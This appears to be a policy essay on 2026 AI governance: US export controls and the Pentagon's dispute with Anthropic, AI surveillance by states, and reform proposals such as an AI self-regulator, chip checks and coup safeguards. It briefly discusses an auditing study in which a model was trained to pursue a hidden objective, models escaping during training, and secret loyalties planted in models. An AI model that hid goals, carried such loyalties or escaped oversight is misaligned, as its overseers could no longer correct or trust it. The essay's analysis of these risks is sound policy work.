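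The letter also relied on a rule about military and intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal position plausible, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build hacking tools. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access.

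No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after it regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. A challenge by Anthropic would have been difficult because the 2018 export-control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers.

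There was little review inside the government either. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which help review licence applications, did not have to approve a letter of this kind. He said the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he attributed that assessment to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

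### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce letter arrived. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations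 the military could carry out.

The disagreement over surveillance was therefore mostly about the word "lawful". If buying people's location records is legal, a contract that permits every lawful use permits an AI system to analyse them. The Pentagon rightly argues that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. That is a good reason for Congress to set the limits, but until it does, a supplier that accepts every lawful use leaves the decision to the officials who would conduct the surveillance.

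On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to its own contract for classified systems. Altman said it contained similar limits, which makes it harder to see why Anthropic's were unacceptable, though the wording may have differed.

In Anthropic (2026), the company's brief to an appeals court in Washington, its lawyers explain that the Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws. Two courts have now reached opposite results:

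- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the Pentagon's measures. She called them "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports. According to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the Pentagon may still choose another supplier, but may not order military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.
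- On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, with one judge dissenting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

The wording of the two laws may explain part of the split. The law at issue in California concerns sabotage by an "adversary", which is a strange word for an American company in a contract dispute, while the other law concerns manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges were also reluctant to interfere with the military. When they refused to suspend the designation earlier in the year, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's choice of AI during a war.

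Anthropic was considering its options after the September ruling, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Pentagon's label still keeps the company out of military contracts.

The four American measures of 2026 left companies with very different means of challenging them:

| Measure | Reason officials gave | Who decided | Review or appeal |
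|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to covered models | Hacking ability | NSA director, after consulting other officials | None in the order, but taking part is formally optional |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | Commerce Department | Negotiation; a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI mentioned only a government request | Unclear | None known; approval came after 12 days |
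| Supply-chain designations | Risk to military systems | Defense secretary | Two courts, with opposite results |

The dispute counts against the view that people who warn of AI catastrophe are helping the state to watch everyone. Anthropic, one of the companies best known for such warnings, refused to assist with domestic surveillance, and the government punished it. The company gained publicity from the refusal but lost a major customer. In September 2025, Microsoft similarly cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft is not known for warnings about extinction, so a company can refuse such work without sharing that concern.

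### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, measures how the Chinese state uses AI against dissent. The economists combined records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a database of news reports. In the quarter after an incident, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs.

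It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Officials buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

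This is good evidence that the technology helped suppress protest, but the economists could not measure its effect directly. Places that bought more of it may also have policed protests more harshly in other ways, and news reports omit unrest that censors hid.

The purchases also helped the companies that won the contracts. In the two years after its first contract, a company produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. The state gained control and its suppliers gained a commercial advantage, so the power of both can grow together.

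### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments also expanded their use of AI surveillance in 2025 and 2026. American immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, citing an official document, that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. The State Department has also used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, as Axios reported in March 2025.

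London's Metropolitan Police used facial recognition to scan more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, according to its own report. It made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. False alerts were rare, but almost everyone scanned was under no suspicion. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to increase the number of facial-recognition vans from 10 to 50.

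Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches in the name of protecting children and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest anyway that June, and the police later said they would not punish those who took part. As in China, the government aimed the technology at a peaceful demonstration, but Hungarians could defy the ban without being arrested.

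In each of these examples, officials justified AI surveillance by citing immigration, crime, terrorism or the protection of children, without needing to warn about AI itself. The examples do not show how common such surveillance is, because journalists tend to find the most objectionable uses.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe made the difference

Most of the surveillance would almost certainly have happened without any talk of AI causing extinction. China's purchases of surveillance technology followed local unrest and began years before such talk reached politicians. It is harder to say the same of the controls on American models, because they do concern the dangers of AI.

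Several facts suggest that extinction warnings were not the main cause. Commerce's legal powers date from 2018, and it had used similar letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. The June order deals with hacking. President Biden's administration took catastrophic risk more seriously, but its 2023 order mainly required reports from companies, which Conner considers small compared with what Trump's administration has built. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as continuing this administration's practice of governing through broad executive discretion that avoids ordinary rules.

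Warnings still played some part. Officials acted after Anthropic itself announced what Mythos could do. A company that said less about its model's hacking abilities might have attracted less attention, at least until somebody misused them. The office that Kessler said assesses frontier models also began as the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up in 2023, when fears of catastrophe were prominent. Trump's officials kept the office but renamed it in 2025. Without those fears, Commerce might have had no experts of its own to consult in June 2026.

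*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the events as securitization, meaning that decisions about who may use a model have moved from open politics into national security. This fits the timing and the secrecy. But the threat officials presented was a cyberattack, which people can fear without believing that AI might end humanity.

The other half of the surveillance argument is that governments reuse safety powers for different ends, and history supports it. Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let agencies collect foreigners' communications. In an opinion released in 2023, the court that supervises the programme found that the FBI had searched the data for 133 people arrested around the protests of 2020, and for about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In Britain, ministers had defended a surveillance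 law from 2000 as a way to fight serious crime, but a council used it to follow a family for almost three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled against the council in 2010, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval. In both countries, the reuse took years to discover and correct.

There is so far no documented case of a government using compute monitoring or safety tests to spy on the public. The clearest reason to worry about it is that the NSA, which decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, also hacks foreign computers. The Congressional Research Service says the review period lets agencies examine models for both offensive and defensive uses. Three days after the June order, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to the agencies' staff.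 An agency could therefore receive a model for a safety test and find it useful for espionage. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits are not public.

Companies can create similar privacy risks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks. That safety purpose is plausible, but the policy also creates a record of what people ask, which a government could demand with a court order.

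### Documents that would settle the question

Much of the uncertainty concerns facts that officials already have on file.

| Document | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Commerce's assessment of Fable 5, with its date | Whether officials had tested the model before 12 June and found it more dangerous than its rivals |
| Messages about Anthropic among Commerce, the White House and the Pentagon, February to July | Whether the contract dispute influenced the export order |
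| Drafts of the June order and the memos that came with them | Whether anyone argued for it from a risk of extinction or loss of control |
| The framework and any legal opinion behind it | Which models it covers, and what happens to a company that declines |
| Logs of who used each model during its review, and for what | Whether agencies used safety access for spying or military work |

A dated assessment that found Fable 5 clearly worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would support the government's account of what happened in June. Retaliation would look more likely if officials wrote the assessment only after sending the letter, or never compared the two models. The logs would be the best test of reuse, but only if they record each session's purpose as well as the user's name.

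A lawsuit may make some of this public. On 1 September Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists four defendants, including the Commerce Department but not the NSA. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

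The lawsuit would not establish why Commerce acted against Anthropic, because the request covers the framework, not the June letter. Freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold properly classified records, which probably rules out the release of the NSA's test and much of the assessment. Congressional committees can examine classified material in private, and Democrats will be able to subpoena the rest when they take control of both houses in January.

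## Rules meant to limit AI risk and concentrated power together

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it restrained one of the largest AI companies and may have kept a hacking tool from criminals. It also used a power that courts could hardly review. Reducing one danger can therefore make another worse. The table compares the main proposals by whether they reduce dangerous development, limit the largest firms and limit the state.

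| Proposal | Reduces dangerous development? | Limits the largest firms? | Limits the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More technical staff in government | Indirectly, because officials can recognise a dangerous model | Yes, officials rely less on company claims | No, the same staff could help it hack or spy |
| Research and auditing money from outside the industry | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, if officials do not choose who gets it |
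| Binding rules on contact between officials and firms | Hardly | Yes | Partly, by exposing private pressure from officials |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Yes, if somebody can act on their findings | Yes | Only if they do not report to it alone |
| A self-regulator like FINRA | Yes, once taking part is compulsory | Depends on who controls its board and budget | At first, but less as federal supervision grows |
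| Privacy-preserving checks on chips | Only if there is a limit to enforce | Yes | They limit what it sees, not what it can order |
| Published criteria, court review and expiry dates | No, and they can slow an emergency order | A little, because every firm can read the rules | Yes |
| Limits on government surveillance with AI | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Safeguards against a seizure of power | Yes for misuse by insiders, less for accidents | Yes | Yes |
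| Open-weight models | No, and they spread dangerous abilities | Partly | Partly, because officials cannot switch them off |
| Public compute | No | Hardly, at its present scale | No, the state decides who uses it |
| Competition law | No, and more rivals may race harder | Yes | No |
| Defensive technology | No, but it reduces the harm | Slightly | Partly, when it protects private communication |

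Only the safeguards against a seizure of power do fairly well on all three counts. Most of the others need a second measure to cover what they leave out.

### Officials who can check what companies say

Officials who depend on companies for technical facts are easy to mislead. Wei and colleagues therefore want more expertise in government and civil society, and full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also want universities, think tanks and auditors to have funding that the industry does not control.

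Some researchers would limit how soon officials can take jobs in the industry. But few people can test a frontier model, and some of them would refuse a government job if a strict ban kept them out of the industry for years afterwards. Better pay and working conditions would make such a ban easier to accept. Most of the experts the researchers interviewed doubted that disclosure alone would do much. One thought outsiders most needed access before anyone had drafted a bill, because the first draft settles how everyone sees the problem.

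The AI Accountability Lab also proposes binding rules, modeled on tobacco control, for how officials and companies deal with each other. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty tell officials to meet cigarette makers only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. This approach does not suit AI well, because officials may need a developer's engineers within the hour if its model breaks into another company's computers, whereas they can study smoking without a cigarette maker's help.

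A public log of meetings between officials and AI companies, and of the documents they exchange, would suit AI better than a ban on contact. Entries about security incidents would be published after a delay. Researchers could then compare a company's letters with the next draft of a rule. The log would also expose government pressure on companies, such as a private request to limit a release.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

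Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

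Giving embedded evaluators employee-like access would be a large change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that outside testers now depend on each company's permission, sign non-disclosure agreements and get access one release at a time. A company that dislikes a tester's findings can decline to invite the tester back. An embedded evaluator could also examine models that a company uses internally and never sells.

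Anthropic published evidence in 2025 that auditors find more when they have more access to a model. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it questions failed. Anthropic ran the exercise itself, on a model it had built for the purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed against a developer that was trying to fool them.

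It is hard to decide whom the evaluators should report to. If they report only to the company, it can hide their findings. If they report only to a security agency, the government alone can see inside every frontier laboratory. Reporting to both a regulator and a congressional committee, with a public summary, would make it harder for the company or the president to suppress a finding.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

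The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them from the business.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says he proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Within days, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also supports the idea, so its advocates include the heads of two companies it would regulate.

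In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of its funding. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's chosen benchmarks would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

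An article in Lawfare argues that this structure suits a collective action problem, since each firm can accept a costly rule if it knows that its rivals must follow it too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) concludes that a self-regulator might suit AI because the technology changes faster than federal rules do, although the newspaper had called a year earlier for abolishing self-regulators as opaque and unaccountable.

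Hassabis's plan would require a test before deployment, but some of the most serious dangers, such as a model escaping during training or speeding up research on its successor, can arise before that test. The plan would only encourage laboratories to maintain good security and vet their staff.

Critics of FINRA disagree about who controls it. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, from an association of lawyers who represent investors, counts 13 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, and argues that the industry still has substantial control. Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*, which counted 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, objected that FINRA is not self-regulatory because the industry does not control it. Seat counts cannot settle the disagreement, because a public governor may depend on the industry in other ways. The Council on Foreign Relations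 article describes a worry that such conflicts gradually shift the board's priorities.

FINRA's decisions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, studied the brokers whom FINRA had expelled and found that it had prioritized cases of open dishonesty and harm to investors. A fully captured regulator would be unlikely to do that. But brokers can ask arbitrators to delete allegations from FINRA's public database. In records from before 2019, brokers tried to remove about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms had made, and won more than 80 percent of the requests that arbitrators decided on the merits. Brokers may have chosen their strongest cases, but customers who had already settled also had little reason to object. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

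Neither FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest of the period. Madoff had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and an outside analyst had repeatedly warned the SEC. The case therefore doesn't show whether self-regulation works better or worse than government regulation.

Self-regulation may also protect companies from the state less than its supporters hope. The Cato Institute describes how the SEC gradually took over decisions from the private bodies it supervised, and accepts that some of this was justified because those bodies can punish firms and exclude them from the market. A federal appeals court also favored more government oversight in 2024, when it ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could keep AI models off the market would probably need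 similar government review.

A private regulator can threaten privacy too. In 2014 FINRA proposed a central database of activity in customers' brokerage accounts. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected that hackers might be able to identify customers even if the database left out their names, and FINRA later dropped the plan.

The biggest difference between finance and AI is the number of firms. No single brokerage supplies much of FINRA's budget. If six frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17 percent, and losing one could force the body to dismiss staff. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from threatening to withhold payment, but six companies could still agree on what they wanted from the regulator much more easily than 3,000 brokerages could.

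The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests using money from outside the industry to pay for the standards that define a safe model, while companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This would reduce the industry's influence over the most important decisions. Secrecy would remain a problem, because a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for foreign spies and might have to classify some of its findings.

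In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a self-regulator as only part of AI oversight. This limit is sensible, and Congress could apply it by assigning technical testing to the self-regulator. The power to block a model or order a slowdown would stay with a public agency whose decisions companies and citizens could challenge in court.

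### Checking chips without reading the data

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit published a way to inspect AI chips that would reveal much less than examining their computations directly. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is training, and the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. An inspector later picks some chips at random and has a trusted computer repeat short stretches of the run to check that the fingerprints match the record. The computer can stay in the developer's building and report only whether the check succeeded.

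Random sampling keeps the inspection small. If a fraction *f* of a site's chips is doing undeclared training, the probability that a sample of *k* chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were undeclared (*f* = 0.01), a sample of 300 chips would catch the developer about 95 percent of the time. If only 100 were undeclared, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same confidence. They would also have to visit often, since 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI treaty, in about six weeks.

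This method works only if a chip's owner, who has physical access to it, cannot forge its fingerprints. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the secret keys that some Intel and AMD processors use to prove which software they are running. Chips for treaty inspections would need much better protection against tampering. The method also cannot find chips at undeclared sites.

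Hiding data from a government does not limit what it can do with a remote off switch for AI chips. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that large AI chips should stop unless three international bodies sign a permission every week. Each permission would work for every chip or for none, so an official could not use the switch to punish one company or reward another. Nobody could use it to stop a single reckless laboratory either, so it would suit a worldwide emergency but not routine enforcement.

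### Limits on what officials can do

Published criteria would correct the most obvious fault in the American system of 2026. Companies could prepare for a review and notice if a competitor got better treatment. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company the government had not briefed might struggle to decide whether to take part. Officials could publish the risks they test for, the score that leads to a restriction and the way to appeal, while keeping the test questions secret so that developers do not train models on them.

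Review by a judge takes time, and delay is dangerous if a model is helping someone attack a hospital. A law could let an order take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless a court extended it. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic lasted 19 days, so under that rule officials would have had to show a judge their evidence to keep the restrictions in place that long.

Expiry dates work best when keeping a power requires a vote. The National Security Agency had used one law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That law came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection. It let the rest of the power lapse in 2020. National emergencies also expire each year, but the president can renew them without a vote, and presidents have kept one concerning Iran in force since 1979.

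These rules do not limit surveillance that is already legal. The US Supreme Court decided in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can still buy similar records from data brokers. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. The EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes, and does not apply to national security.

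Legal limits on who can use safety-monitoring records could make the monitoring more acceptable, though they do not make a frontier model safer. If the law barred police, tax and immigration officials from using a register of data centres or a log of model tests, people would have less reason to fear that the government had created these records to watch them.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

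The safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose in *AI-Enabled Coups* include:

- training models to refuse to help with a coup, and giving government and military systems a duty to obey the law and not one leader;
- auditing models for secret loyalties, and securing them against insiders who might add some;
- giving several independent institutions access to the most capable models, so that no group has them to itself;
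- monitoring how a developer's own staff use its models, and protecting employees who report abuse;
- buying military AI from more than one supplier.

Several measures meant to limit concentrated power also reduce the risk of an AI that acts against everyone. An audit that could find a model's secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive might also find a goal that nobody intended. Security that stops an insider from altering a model also makes it harder for a foreign state to steal the model.

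Sharing access is harder. If Congress and the courts could use models as good as the president's, they could check the executive branch's claims and investigate it faster. But each institution with access gives thieves another target. Letting the other branches use the models through a secure service, without giving them the weights, would keep most of the benefit, although the company running the service could cut them off.

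A model that refuses illegal orders also needs a way to tell which orders are illegal. Lawyers can disagree about that for years, as the fight over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows. The safeguard is therefore most useful in flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote. Human soldiers have also sometimes refused orders in flagrant cases.

### The decentralist alternative

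Decentralists doubt that any regulator will stay honest, and would rather make sure that nobody controls AI. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports their view, because a hospital or newspaper that had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it regardless of what Commerce ordered. Open weights also let researchers study a model without its developer's permission, and stop a supplier from raising prices or withdrawing service.

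Amodei objects that open weights favour whoever has the most chips. He has an interest in this argument because he heads a company that sells closed models, but the arithmetic supports it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, enough to run about 1,700 copies of an open model for every one that a university with 1,000 H100s could run. This gap hardly matters to a newspaper that needs one reliable copy, but it could decide a contest in scientific research or cyberattacks.

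Public compute is the usual answer, but so far there is very little of it. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. That is about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI was using. It is enough for academics to test and adapt models, but not to compete at the frontier. A public cluster large enough to compete would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a government would decide who could use it.

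Competition law can limit the largest firms without a new AI agency. A court could stop a cloud company from cutting off a developer that competes with it, or undo an exclusive contract. But more equal competitors may race harder. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. That would leave fewer companies racing, but a competition authority might see this as a dominant firm absorbing its main rival.

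In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Buterin takes the danger of AI more seriously than most decentralists do. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 10 percent. He proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not need a central authority: air filtering, early detection of disease, software that can be proved secure mathematically, encryption, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. Air filtering, for example, protects people from an engineered virus without anyone having to know who made it or monitor people at home.

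The programme fails wherever attack still takes fewer resources than defence, or where defence comes too late. Someone can download a model in an afternoon, while fitting better ventilation in a country's schools and offices takes years. Buterin's proposal for a chip switch suggests he does not expect defence to be enough in every case.

### Where the camps could agree and where they must choose

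Both left and right support published rules. Thierer and Conner, who want very different amounts of regulation, both object to the secret framework, and Amodei wants a regulator to follow a set procedure. Restrictions on domestic surveillance would satisfy many critical scholars and free-market critics, and Anthropic lost Pentagon business over the same issue. Howard, Buterin, and Sastry and colleagues all want more work on defences. Most camps should also accept whistleblower protection, because it helps people expose a dangerous model, a captured regulator or an illegal spying programme.

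The disagreement is much harder to settle for a model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Publishing its weights would disperse power but put the ability to make the virus beyond anyone's control. Keeping them secret would give a company or government an advantage over everyone else. Safety should come first in this case because a pandemic can't be undone, while courts and voters can sometimes take power away from a company. Only the weights of models that fail a published test should be kept secret, and independent researchers should have supervised access to those models. The case for secrecy is far weaker for a model that is merely very good at writing software.

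If a slowdown binds only companies, government laboratories may pull ahead, and people who fear the state would have good reason to oppose it. Shortly before publishing his 2023 essay, Buterin ran nine polls on Twitter asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it for everyone by ten years. The polls named different companies, governments and international bodies as the monopolist, and delay won every time. His followers are not representative of the public, but their answers suggest that some decentralists would accept a pause if it bound everyone. Inspectors would need to enter military data centres to enforce such a pause, and governments would be much slower to open these than commercial ones.
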